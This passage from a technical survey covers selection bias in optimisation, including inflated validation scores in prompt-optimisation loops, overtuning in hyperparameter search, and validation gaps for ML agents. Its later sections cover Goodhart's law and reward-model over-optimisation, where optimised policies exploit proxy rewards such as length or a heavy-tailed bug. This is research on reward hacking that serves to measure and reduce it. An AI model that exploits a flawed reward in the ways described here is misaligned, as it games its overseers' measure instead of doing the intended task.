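For $b = 100$ and $N = 10{,}000$, the limit is 6 percentage points. It covers all the short solutions at once, so it holds however the agent searched among them. This 6-point limit does not apply to the majority vote above, which takes about 1,000 bits to describe, one for each rule the optimiser may have reversed. With that many bits and only 1,000 examples, the limit is 59 points, which rules out almost nothing.

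### A model of keep-if-better loops

Hu and Tang's *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* gives the most detailed measurements of how reusing a selection set affects a search. In each generation of their main experiments, a language model sees its current instruction and four examples it got wrong, then writes four new instructions. The loop scores these on the selection set and adopts the best one if it beats the current instruction, a rule Hu and Tang call greedy acceptance. Most systems of this kind use the same selection set throughout.

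For new instruction $i$, they split the measured gain over the current instruction into three parts:

$$g_i = \Delta_i + c + \eta_i.$$

The true gain $\Delta_i$ has standard deviation $\tau$ across new instructions. The error $c$ is the same for all of them because the loop compares each one with the same current instruction on the same examples. If the current instruction scored too high on these examples by chance, every new one seems worse than it is. The last term, $\eta_i$, is the new instruction's own error, with standard deviation $\sigma$.

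The shared error doesn't affect which of the $K$ new instructions comes first, though it can affect whether the loop adopts it. If all the terms are normal and independent, the winner's measured gain exceeds its true gain by an average of

$$\frac{\sigma^2\, k(K)}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}} + \mathbb{E}[c],$$

where $k(K)$ is again the average of the largest of $K$ standard normal draws. The first term is the overstatement from the earlier example, but it now includes only the error that differs between candidates. On newly drawn examples, $c$ averages zero.

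For four new instructions, $k(4) = 1.03$. Suppose their true gains have a standard deviation of 7 points and each instruction's own error has a variance of 0.1 per example, towards the upper end of what Hu and Tang measured. With 16 examples, $\sigma$ is 7.9 points and the overstatement is 6.1 points. With 256 examples, both fall, to 2.0 and about 0.6 points respectively.

Loops adopt only instructions with a positive measured gain, which selects for luck a second time. Hu and Tang allowed for this and compared the model with the 72 changes their loops adopted in the first generation, before any reuse. With 16 examples, the average overstatement was 9.1 points, against a predicted 9.0. With 64 examples it was 3.2 against 3.8, and with 256 it was 0.1 against 1.3. The agreement holds only on average. In two individual settings with 16 examples, the model predicted overstatements of 5.9 and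 7.0 points, but the actual figures were 1.9 and 12.9.

The formula no longer applies directly after the first adoption, because the current instruction has already won on these examples. Its score is probably too high, which makes $c$ negative on average unless the new instructions' scores are inflated too. A new instruction then has to beat an inflated score, a possible mechanism that Hu and Tang call lock-in. It can block both harmful and good changes. With 16 examples, changes adopted against an earlier winner were overstated by an average of 5.2 points, compared with 9.7 under the model for new examples. This fits lock-in, although the experiment did not isolate the cause. The overstatements still accumulated over a run, with inflation relative to the first instruction rising from an average of 7.6 points in the first three generations to 13.6 points in generations 11 to 20.

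### The pre-registered experiment

Hu and Tang committed in writing to five hypotheses and a design before their main runs. They tested Qwen2.5 models in four settings. Models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters were each tested on TREC, where the model sorts questions into 50 types. The smaller model was also tested on Banking77, which has 77 types of customer request, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each condition had eight runs with different random seeds, and 600 held-out items stood in for the true objective. The examples of mistakes came from a separate pool, so the size of the selection set affected only the evaluation.

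The table shows results for the greedy loops. Gain is the improvement in held-out accuracy over the first instruction, in percentage points. Inflation is the final selection score minus held-out accuracy.

| Setting | Held-out gain, 16 items | Held-out gain, 256 items | Inflation, 16 items | Inflation, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, smaller model | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| TREC, larger model | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
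| Banking77 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

Inflation was 13 to 20 points with 16 items and 1 to 5 points with 256. The reduction was statistically significant in every setting except Banking77 ($p = 0.058$). Judged by held-out gains, the larger set led to a clearly better instruction on TREC, but the difference on GSM8K was within the margin of error. On Banking77 with 16 items, the selection score rose by 12.5 points during the run while held-out accuracy fell slightly.

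The experiment also tested stricter rules for adopting a change. One required a significant result on McNemar's test, which uses only the items where exactly one of the two instructions succeeds. Another chose a winner on half of the selection set and confirmed it on the other half. A third used the expected true gain, calculated from an earlier pilot. None of them beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. With 16 items, the pilot-based rule ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance on average and the confirmation rule 1.6 points below, and neither difference was significant. The McNemar rule accepted almost no changes with so few items, and on TREC it ended 7.4 points below greedy acceptance with the smaller model and 12.3 points below with the larger.

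The pilot-based rule did better when Hu and Tang replayed single decisions and drew new items for each. With 16 items, an average greedy decision lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points, and the pilot-based rule did 0.77 points better. These replays contain no lock-in. In a complete run, the current instruction's inflated score may already make new instructions harder to accept under the greedy rule, which would leave a stricter rule with less to gain. An acceptance rule, including a test such as PACE that limits false acceptances, therefore needs to be tested in complete runs.

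### Larger sets or more candidates

Hu and Tang also examined GEPA and MIPROv2, two widely used programs for improving prompts. GEPA uses a language model to reflect on failures, rewrites the instruction, and returns the version with the best validation score. In these tests, MIPROv2 generated 16 instructions, then searched among them by Bayesian optimisation.

After 1,000 evaluations with 16 validation items, GEPA's validation score on TREC rose by 38.8 points, but its held-out score rose by 19.2. On Banking77, the validation gain was 18.8 points and the held-out gain was 1.2. On GSM8K, where the model already solved 95 per cent of the problems, validation scores rose by 6.2 points while held-out scores fell by 0.9. With 256 items, validation and held-out gains differed by at most 3 points. Extending the 16-item runs on TREC to 2,250 evaluations increased the validation gain to 45.0 points,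 while the held-out gain was 18.5. These figures concern the scores GEPA uses for selection and do not contradict its published gains, which were measured on separate test sets.

The small set made GEPA's scores far too optimistic but didn't make its final instruction detectably worse. After 2,250 evaluations, the held-out gain on TREC was 18.5 points with 16 items and 19.0 with 256. This is probably the same trade-off as between methods A and B. By that point GEPA had collected 91 candidates with 16 items per full evaluation, and nine with 256. The extra search seems to have made up for the less reliable choice among candidates.

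MIPROv2 had the same candidates with either set, so the smaller set did not let it try more of them. Its held-out gain on TREC was 5.8 points with 16 items and 11.4 with 256, and the larger set did better for all five seeds. The larger set also required 16 times as many evaluations. A comparison of selection-set sizes therefore depends on whether the benchmark fixes the number of candidates or the total number of evaluations.

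### Checking the final gain on unused items

Developers can remove the bias from a loop's reported gain by scoring its first and last instructions on items not used in the search. Hu and Tang tested this on 151 runs with 16 selection items. The table gives, in percentage points, the average error (bias) and the root-mean-square error, which also counts errors that cancel in the average.

| Estimate of the gain | Extra evaluations | Bias | Root-mean-square error |
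|---|---|---|---|
| Selection score | 0 | 10.8 | 15.5 |
| Selection score after shrinkage | 0 | 0.7 | 10.7 |
| 16 unused items | 32 | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| 64 unused items | 128 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| 128 unused items | 256 | −0.1 | 4.4 |

The check on 64 items adds only a tenth to the 1,280 evaluations of a typical run. Shrinkage needs no extra evaluations and nearly removes the bias on average, but it cannot correct the error that all candidates share on a reused set. With greedy acceptance, the remaining bias ranged from −8.5 to 5.8 points across settings.

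An error of 5.7 points is still nearly as large as the average true gain in these runs, 6.2 points. Hu and Tang estimate that measuring gains of a few points would take a few hundred unused items. A small check can also be less accurate than the selection score. In runs that selected on 256 items, the selection score was biased but had a root-mean-square error of 4.7 points, compared with 6.7 for an unbiased check on 64 unused items.

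### Overtuning in hyperparameter optimisation

Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that developers choose before training a model. To tune them, developers usually train many configurations and keep the one with the lowest validation error. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) asked how often continued tuning replaces a good configuration with one that is worse on new data.

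At any time $t$, the configuration with the lowest validation error so far is the incumbent, $\lambda^*_t$. Schneider and colleagues define overtuning as

$$\text{test}(\lambda^*_t) - \min_{t' \le t}\, \text{test}(\lambda^*_{t'}),$$

where $\text{test}$ is the true error, which they estimate on separate data. Overtuning is thus the amount by which the current incumbent is worse than the best incumbent up to that time. It differs from inflation. If every validation error is 3 points too low, inflation is 3 points, but the ranking is right and there is no overtuning.

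To compare overtuning across tasks, Schneider and colleagues divide it by the largest improvement in true error that any incumbent achieved over the first configuration. Suppose the true error starts at 20 per cent, falls to 15 and ends at 16. Overtuning is then 1 percentage point, and relative overtuning is 0.2. If the error instead ends at 21 per cent, relative overtuning is 1.2, and the user would have done better to keep the first configuration. They call values above 1 severe.

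They applied this measure to tuning runs from seven earlier studies. About 60 per cent of the runs showed no overtuning, and about 10 per cent showed severe overtuning. The rates varied widely between studies. One study had almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half of the runs showed some and more than 15 per cent showed severe overtuning. These percentages exclude the 38.5 per cent of runs in which no incumbent improved the test result by more than 0.001, because the division used in the measure becomes unstable in those runs. Some of the excluded runs may have ended with a configuration worse than the first, so severe overtuning could be more common than 10 per cent.

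A further analysis related overtuning to the experimental set-up in 14,400 random-search runs, each of which tried 500 configurations. Tuning with 5,000 examples roughly halved the odds of overtuning compared with 500. Cross-validation gets more from the same data by splitting it into several parts and using each in turn for validation. Five repetitions of five-fold cross-validation reduced the odds by 38 per cent compared with a single split. The type of model mattered more than either, with odds five times as high for CatBoost, a flexible method based on decision trees, as for a simple linear model. Longer tuning increased the risk at first, but the effect then levelled off.

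### Validation and test scores on MLE-bench

AI agents that build machine-learning models face the same problem, but they usually write the evaluation code themselves. MLE-bench tests such agents on past competitions from Kaggle, a website for data-science contests, and counts how often their submissions would have won a medal. Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, 2025) ran several agents on 22 of these competitions. The agents repeatedly wrote and revised programs, then submitted the one with the best validation score.

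Over 24 hours, the AIDE agent's validation scores kept improving while its test scores levelled off and then fell slightly. To measure the effect of selecting on validation scores, Toledo and colleagues chose each agent's final program by its test score instead. This raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the agent, so the agents had already written better programs than the ones they submitted. Submitting the three programs with the best validation scores and counting only the one with the best test score recovered much of the difference.

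The oracle's advantage somewhat overstates how much a better selection rule could improve results. Test sets are finite too, so the highest test score among the programs is partly due to luck, and a rule can't select for that luck without access to the test set.

Toledo and colleagues also let test scores guide the whole search. For agents that used tree search or an evolutionary algorithm, this worked no better than using test scores only to pick the final program. For greedy agents, which always revise the program with the highest score, the final choice accounted for only a little over 60 per cent of the loss. Validation errors evidently also misdirected their search, probably because a greedy agent can base all its later revisions on one program with an inflated score.

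Toledo and colleagues described the gap as overfitting, but later work on the same benchmark points to another cause. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) noted that earlier agents chose their own data splits and reported their own scores. A program could therefore win because of a lucky split or a bug that produced a perfect score. Their own agent trains on 80 per cent of the labelled data. A separate process scores its programs on a fixed, hidden 10 per cent, and the last 10 per cent is used only to choose the final submission.

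They tested this agent on 30 competitions and measured its average percentile on the human leaderboards. With self-reported scores, it reached 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72. With the fixed hidden splits, it reached 71.8 and then 76.0. The paper's text gives somewhat smaller differences than its results table. Choosing the final program by its score on unseen examples, rather than on the examples used in the search, made only a marginal difference, and test results kept improving either way. Unseen examples should have given noticeably better results if the agent had been adapting to the particular examples it searched on.

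This is good evidence that memorising the search examples was not the main problem at this scale. It is weaker evidence about which change helped, because the new protocol fixed the splits, hid the labels and removed the agent's own scoring code at once. Hambardzumyan and colleagues expect that true overfitting could become a problem once agents have more computing time.

### The same examples or new ones each time

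An optimiser can draw new validation examples for every candidate, which turns fixed error into noise. This prevents adaptation to one particular set, but it makes comparisons between candidates less precise because some are scored on easier examples than others.

Experiments have given conflicting results on the net effect. Hu and Tang tested new examples in every generation on TREC, with 64 items and three runs. The held-out gain was 14.4 points, compared with 21.3 when the loop reused its set. With new examples, the loop adopted twice as many changes and a larger share of them were harmful, although the latter difference was not significant. It also had fewer valid candidates per generation, so the test is only suggestive.

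Schneider and colleagues analysed random-search runs for hyperparameter tuning that drew a new split for each configuration. Across all conditions, drawing new splits made overtuning slightly more common. But it reduced overtuning when each configuration was evaluated on a single split and the measure was ROC AUC (the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one). In that case, the chosen configuration came 0.0057 closer to the best one tried, even though the gap between validation and test scores grew by 0.0548. The method with the smaller gap is therefore not necessarily the better one.

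The type of search may explain the disagreement. Random search tries the same configurations regardless of their scores, so a misleading score matters only for the final choice. A keep-if-better loop builds on every change it adopts. When most proposals are harmful, new examples in each generation give harmful ones another chance to look good, and the losses add up.

### When the order of methods changes

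*Bayesian Optimization is Superior to Random Search for Machine Learning Hyperparameter Tuning* (Turner, Eriksson and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2020 Black-Box Optimization Challenge, an early large comparison of optimisers on machine-learning tasks. Sixty-five teams submitted optimisers, which could evaluate 128 configurations on each of 60 final problems. The top 20 all used a model of the objective to guide the search. Random search would have needed about 15,500 evaluations to match the winner. The challenge did not settle whether validation and test data rank optimisers in the same order.

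The teams could not see the final problems, which protected the ranking against optimisers that fitted only the practice problems. But the score on each problem was the best validation value the optimiser found, so an optimiser that exploited peculiarities of the validation data would have scored better. The second-placed team, Liu, Tunguz and Titericz, also measured candidate optimisers on separate hold-out data, and argued in *GPU Accelerated Exhaustive Search for Optimal Ensemble of Black-Box Optimization Algorithms* (2020) that the hold-out score mattered more. Turner and colleagues published no ranking on test data, so the challenge cannot show whether the order would have changed.

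Later evidence suggests that its main conclusion still holds. Schneider and colleagues summarise a 2025 study by Schröder and colleagues, who compared Bayesian optimisation with random search on 64 datasets. Bayesian optimisation had the larger gap between validation and test scores but still did slightly better on the test data, so the gap affected the scores without changing which method ranked higher.

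Schneider and colleagues found that HEBO, the Bayesian optimiser behind the winning entry of 2020, ended closer to the best configuration it had tried than random search did to its own best. But the two methods tried different configurations, so this does not establish which one returned the better model.

Hu and Tang's results include both kinds of case. The table compares apparent gains, measured on the selection set, with held-out gains, both in percentage points. In the rows for the loop, the starting instruction was already good.

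| Comparison | Task | Apparent gains | Held-out gains | Same order? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA and MIPROv2, 16 items | TREC | 38.8 and 11.2 | 19.2 and 5.8 | Yes |
| GEPA and MIPROv2, 16 items | Banking77 | 18.8 and 5.0 | 1.2 and −1.6 | Yes |
| GEPA and MIPROv2, 256 items | TREC | 15.9 and 12.1 | 18.9 and 11.4 | Yes |
| MIPROv2 with 16 and 256 items | Banking77 | 5.0 and 2.5 | −1.6 and 0.1 | No |
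| Loop with 16 and 256 items | TREC | 14.8 and 6.0 | −1.5 and 4.6 | No |
| Loop with 16 and 256 items | Banking77 | 11.7 and 3.6 | 0.2 and 2.0 | No |

GEPA stays ahead of MIPROv2 in all three comparisons, although the two had different evaluation budgets. The size of its lead is unreliable: on Banking77 with 16 items, an apparent lead of 13.8 points shrinks to 2.8 on held-out data. The order reverses only where the selection sets differ in size, because the smaller set inflates scores much more. Someone who compared two published prompt optimisers by their own validation scores could rank them wrongly in this way without noticing that one had used fewer items. The held-out differences in the last three rows are small or uncertain, and none supports the large apparent advantage of the 16-item version.

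Validation error can also change which method wins on the test data, because it can harm one search more than another. The next table shows a rough calculation from Toledo and colleagues' results. The middle column shows how much each agent's medal rate rose when test scores guided both the search and the final choice, and the last column adds this rise to the standard result. AIRA is the team's own set of prompts for writing and revising programs.

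| Agent | Medal rate with validation scores | Increase with test scores | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE, greedy | 39.8 | 16.6 | 56.4 |
| AIRA, greedy | 45.5 | 15.0 | 60.5 |
| AIRA, tree search | 47.7 | 9.4 | 57.1 |

With test scores, greedy search would lead tree search by 3.4 points. Using validation scores instead lowers greedy search's result by 5.6 points more than tree search's, which puts tree search ahead by 2.2. This is the reversal described at the start, where the difference in losses exceeds the original lead. Toledo and colleagues do not make this comparison, and differences of two or three points are small on a benchmark where results vary a lot between runs. Hambardzumyan and colleagues raise a similar doubt about another result from the same experiments, that advanced search policies brought no benefit with AIDE's prompts. They point out that evaluation errors could have hidden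 a real difference between the policies.

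## Goodhart's law and learned reward models

The errors of a finite validation set come from random sampling, so a different set would favour different candidates. A learned reward model can also have systematic errors. For example, if it scores long answers too highly, an optimiser can keep raising the proxy score by making answers longer, even when this makes them worse.

Goodhart's law applies to both cases. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. In the popular version, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

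### Four variants of the law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms.

| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high score also selects for error in the score | A basketball team picks players by height alone, and some of them play badly |
| Extremal | Very high scores occur where the measure no longer tracks the goal | Longer answers are usually better, but the longest are mostly padding |
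| Causal | Intervening to raise the measure breaks its link with the goal | A teacher raises pupils' grades without teaching them more |
| Adversarial | Someone with different goals exploits the measure | A government pays for dead cobras, and people breed cobras |

The optimiser's curse is the regressional variant, and shrinkage can correct for it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), the source of the basketball example, calls this variant the easiest to beat for that reason. Shrinkage doesn't fix the other three, because it assumes scores relate to true values in a known way, even for the highest scores. In the extremal variant the relationship changes there, and in the causal and adversarial variants somebody's actions change it.

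The online essay *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects to counting the regressional variant as Goodhart's law, because the variant only describes the unavoidable error of selecting on an imperfect measure, whereas the law is about things going unexpectedly wrong. For an optimiser, the practical difference is whether searching harder still helps.

### A curve that flattens and a curve that turns down

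Reward misspecification means the proxy is wrong in a systematic direction, so stronger optimisation can lower the true objective rather than just raise it less. Best-of-$n$ sampling illustrates how this differs from random error. In this method, a language model writes $n$ answers to a question, and the user receives the one with the highest proxy score.

In the first case, true quality has a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy adds an independent error of the same size. Both are normal, so the chosen answer has an average quality of $k(n)/\sqrt{2}$, by the earlier formula. In the second case, the proxy is the answer's length $L$, measured in standard deviations from the average and also normal. True quality is

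$$f = L - \tfrac14 (L^2 - 1),$$

so it improves with length up to two standard deviations above the average and then declines.

| Answers $n$ | True quality, random error | True quality, length as proxy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.11 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.14 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.83 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.37 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.44 | −0.81 |

The proxy score rises with $n$ throughout the table in both cases. With random error, each increase in $n$ improves the answer, though by less and less. With length as the proxy, quality peaks at around a hundred answers or fewer, and the longest of a million answers is worse than one chosen at random.

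On ordinary answers, length has a correlation of 0.94 with true quality, while the proxy with random error has a correlation of only 0.71. A test on these answers would therefore not reveal the danger that length stops being the more accurate proxy when somebody optimises it hard.

### Errors with heavy tails

Unbiased errors can also mislead an optimiser if a few of them are enormous. The tail of a distribution describes how quickly large values become rarer. A light tail, such as the normal distribution's, shrinks at least exponentially fast, while a heavy tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

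Suppose true values are standard normal and the independent error has standard deviation 1.73. The table gives the average true value of candidates with a given score when the error is normal and when it follows Student's $t$ distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has a heavy tail.

| Observed score | Normal error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 0.41 |
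| 20 | 5.00 | 0.20 |

With normal error, a very high score requires both a good candidate and a lucky error, so the true value keeps rising with the score. When the error is heavy-tailed, a very high score is far more likely to come from one huge error than from a good candidate, so a score of 20 is weaker evidence of a good candidate than a score of 5. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) derives the general result that proxy and goal are negatively correlated among the top scores if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal.

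Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied what this means for training language models. Developers usually try to limit the damage from a faulty reward model by keeping the trained model close to the original one. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each possible answer, and its distance from the original policy $\pi_0$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

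$$D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_x \pi(x) \ln \frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}.$$

This limit fails when the reward is heavy-tailed. Suppose a bug gives one answer in a million a score of 10,000, while other answers average zero. A policy that raises the frequency of such answers to one in a thousand has an average score of 10, but its KL divergence is only 0.006, compared with 0.19 for choosing the better of two answers. The other 999 answers in a thousand are as good as before, so the user gains nothing from the higher score.

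Kwa and colleagues proved results for optimisation that limits or penalises KL divergence, and for optimisation that accepts any candidate scoring above a threshold.

| Optimisation | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| KL limit | Heavy-tailed proxy reward with a finite mean | Some policies have arbitrarily high proxy reward at almost no KL; if true value is light-tailed, theirs is no better than the original policy's |
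| Weakening KL penalty | Light-tailed error and true value, independent of each other; no upper limit on true value | True value grows without limit |
| Rising threshold | Heavy-tailed error, independent of a true value with a sufficiently lighter tail | True value falls back to the overall average |
| Rising threshold | Error tail lighter than any exponential, independent of true value; no upper limit on true value | True value grows without limit |

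The first result does not require independence, but it only establishes that such policies exist, not that training would find them. The reassuring results all require independence, and a proxy that is right on average isn't enough. In a counterexample by Kwa and colleagues, true values are standard normal. The score is exact except for candidates with a true value between −1 and 1, whose scores have a normal error with variance 4. Extreme scores then come almost entirely from these mediocre candidates. However high the threshold, the average true value of the selected candidates approaches only 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but among the mediocre candidates, those near 1 need the least luck.)

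To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two open reward models. The scores one of them gave to 16,000 answers from a chat model were close to normally distributed. A search for token sequences with unusually high scores found none extreme enough to make the bug in the example above plausible. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors. If the errors were also independent of quality, hard optimisation should keep improving the answers, but earlier experiments had found that it eventually makes them worse. Kwa and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to dependence between errors and quality, since features that raise a score undeservedly may also lower the true quality, as excessive length does in the earlier example.

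### Experiments that hide a reference reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then optimise a language model against that reward model. Over-optimisation occurs when true quality declines while the proxy score keeps rising. Measuring it would require new human ratings at many stages of training, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a substitute for human raters.

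A large reward model stands in for the true objective. It labels pairs of answers, and the researchers train a smaller reward model on these labels. The optimiser sees the smaller model's score, which serves as the proxy. During optimisation, the researchers record this score and the large model's score, which is called the gold or reference reward.

Two studies from autumn 2026 extend this design. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much improvement a given amount of preference data can support. With $M$ comparisons and a KL limit of $K$, they prove that the average gain in true reward is at most

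$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true rewards, which the theory assumes are independent and normally distributed, and $p$ is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. The term with $M$ arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and give no information about others. The optimiser can therefore do no better than choose the best of about $2pM$ normal draws. If every response suits the prompt, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises this limit by only 37 per cent.

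In the experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the labels, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 8,192 answers and recorded the highest reference reward at any $n$. For the smallest proxy, a curve proportional to $\sqrt{\ln M}$ plus a constant explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, against 57 per cent for a straight line in $M$. A curve in $\ln M$ explained 99.0 per cent, so the two curves were barely distinguishable on this data. Similar curves also fitted the results when about a third of the labels were wrong and when a smooth reweighting of the answers replaced best-of-$n$.

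The formula explains why gains level off but not why they turn down. It assumes that the proxy is the best possible estimate from the data, so the proxy doesn't overstate the winner's reward on average. A trained reward model may overstate it. Locating the measured peak also requires the true reward, much as the best-visited score does, so a user who sees only the proxy does not know at which $n$ to stop.

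### A more accurate judge can train a worse model

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tests whether the more accurate of two reward models is also the better one to optimise against. The reward models are language models that read two stories and pick the better one. Some answer directly, and others write out their reasoning first. The reference is a larger model trained on Reddit votes for stories. It agreed with the votes on 79 per cent of new pairs.

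The reasoning judges agreed with the reference more often on a fixed test set, at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Raychev and colleagues then used each judge to train a policy. The policy repeatedly wrote two new stories, the judge chose one, and training made stories like the chosen one more likely. The reference compared the policies in pairs to give them Elo ratings. A lead of 126 Elo points usually means winning about two comparisons in three.

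| Policy size | Judge size | Lead of direct over reasoning judge, at each run's peak | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

Policies trained with direct judges, which were less accurate than the reasoning judges, did better in seven of eight settings, with an average lead of 126 points. The intervals leave out the variation between training runs, so the individual rows are less certain than they look. Comparing the policies at the end of training would have widened the average lead by about 70 points, because those trained with reasoning judges fell further from their peaks.

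Higher accuracy also failed to predict a better policy when two versions of the same judge were compared. A reasoning judge agreed with the reference on 79.2 per cent of test pairs after 250 training steps and on 82.3 per cent after 300, but the earlier version trained the better policy.

The fixed test set contains stories by people, but a policy under training produces stories that are less and less like them. A judge's accuracy on the human stories may not carry over to the policy's stories, as with length in the example above. But the experiment doesn't isolate this explanation, or show that reasoning is harmful, because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently. Making the judges larger helped more consistently, even when they were already larger than the policy.

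### The formulas of 2022 and the effect of wrong labels

Gao and colleagues used a reference with 6 billion parameters and proxies with 3 million to 3 billion. They measured optimisation by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy. The reference reward followed one formula for best-of-$n$ and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

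The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. For best-of-$n$, the KL divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, for instance, the best-of-$n$ gain peaks at 1 with about 150 answers and falls to 0.75 with about 22,000. The gain always returns to zero at twice the peak's distance in best-of-$n$ and at $e \approx 2.7$ times the peak's distance in reinforcement learning, so the decline is slower in reinforcement learning.

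Gao and colleagues attribute the gap between the initial slopes of the proxy and the reference to the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, and the decline, governed by $\beta$, mainly to the extremal variant. In the length example, the length of the longest answer grows roughly in proportion to $d$, and its quality has a linear term and a negative squared term, as in the best-of-$n$ formula.

They chose the formulas by trying several, so the fit alone would be weak evidence. But they chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$. More preference data also helped, but training four times on the same comparisons made no difference to the reference reward. Repetition did not remove the fixed error, just as it does not with a reused validation set. The survey *Reward Hacking in the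 Era of Large Models* (2026) describes over-optimisation as consistent across alignment methods and model sizes.

The labels in this experiment always matched the reference, but human raters often disagree with one another. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) therefore repeats the experiment both with correct labels and with 25 per cent of the labels reversed. Wrong labels are noise at collection, but training a reward model on them turns that noise into fixed error in the model.

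Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data from different random starting points and compared three ways of combining their scores: taking the average, taking the lowest, and subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average. Suppose three models score one answer 5, 5 and 11, and another 6, 6 and 6. The average ranks the first answer higher, though one model may have overrated it. The lowest score ranks the second answer higher, as does the penalised average if the penalty is half the variance.

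In best-of-$n$ sampling with correct labels, none of the three combinations over-optimised, and each improved the final reference reward by up to about 30 per cent over a single model. With 25 per cent wrong labels, the plain average over-optimised, but the two cautious methods did not. Testing only with correct labels would therefore have given little reason to prefer the cautious methods.

In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced over-optimisation but needed a small KL penalty to eliminate it. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, which removed much of the gain. For their main comparison, Coste and colleagues chose the penalty that gave each method the best final performance on the reference reward. Users could not tune the penalty this way, so the comparison shows what each method can achieve with an ideal setting.

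### What counts as equal optimisation

A comparison of methods also depends on how it measures the amount of optimisation. Gao and colleagues found that best-of-$n$ gains reference reward at a much smaller KL divergence than reinforcement learning, but also starts to over-optimise at a smaller KL divergence. Best-of-$n$ therefore looks better when the KL limit is low.

When Gao and colleagues compared the two methods at equal proxy scores, the curves were much more alike. Reinforcement learning had the larger gap between proxy and reference reward at first, but it reached a higher peak in reference reward. They conclude that KL divergence shouldn't be used to compare different optimisation methods. Some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting either reward, while a small, well-aimed change can have a large effect.

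Stopping each method at its highest reference reward avoids the choice of scale, but again relies on information users do not have. A practical comparison would give each method the same computing budget and a proxy-only stopping rule, then score the policy it returns. This corresponds to scoring the recommended point on a noisy test function.

### The reference reward is itself a model

The main objection to these experiments is that the hidden true objective is only another reward model. Gao and colleagues acknowledge two gaps, one between the proxy and the labels and one between the labels and what people want, but their design measures only the first. Reward models may also share errors. If the hidden model rewards padding as much as the proxy does, the experiment will record padded answers as an improvement.

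Shared errors could also determine which method scores higher in a comparison. The reference judge used by Raychev and colleagues answers directly and belongs to the same model family as the training judges, so it may favour policies trained by direct judges. When they checked this with a much larger judge, it preferred the policy trained by the direct judge in 42 of 80 pairs of stories, close to an even split, but this judge also came from the same family and answered directly.

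Another reason for doubt is that, in one setting, 94 per cent of the stories that the policy with the direct judge produced at its peak rating had the same opening line. Many readers would object to this repetition, but a reference that compares two stories at a time cannot detect it across a whole collection.

The experiments need a target that the optimiser cannot see and that the proxy has learned imperfectly from labels. The reference model provides one even if it is not a perfect judge of writing, and it can score thousands of answers consistently, which human raters cannot. If optimising a proxy lowers the score given by the model that supplied its labels, then ordinary reward learning can produce over-optimisation, and human labels offer no obvious protection.

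This defence works well for the claim that over-optimisation occurs, because several teams have found it with different references. It is weaker for rankings of methods, which may depend on which reference is used. To confirm the ranking of direct and reasoning judges, researchers would need people to rate stories from several stages of training.

### Gridworlds with a hidden performance function

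In a small artificial environment, the designers can write down the true objective exactly. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) does this for a set of environments in which an agent moves around a grid of at most ten by ten cells. The agent receives a visible reward, and the benchmark also scores it with a hidden performance function. In some environments the two differ.

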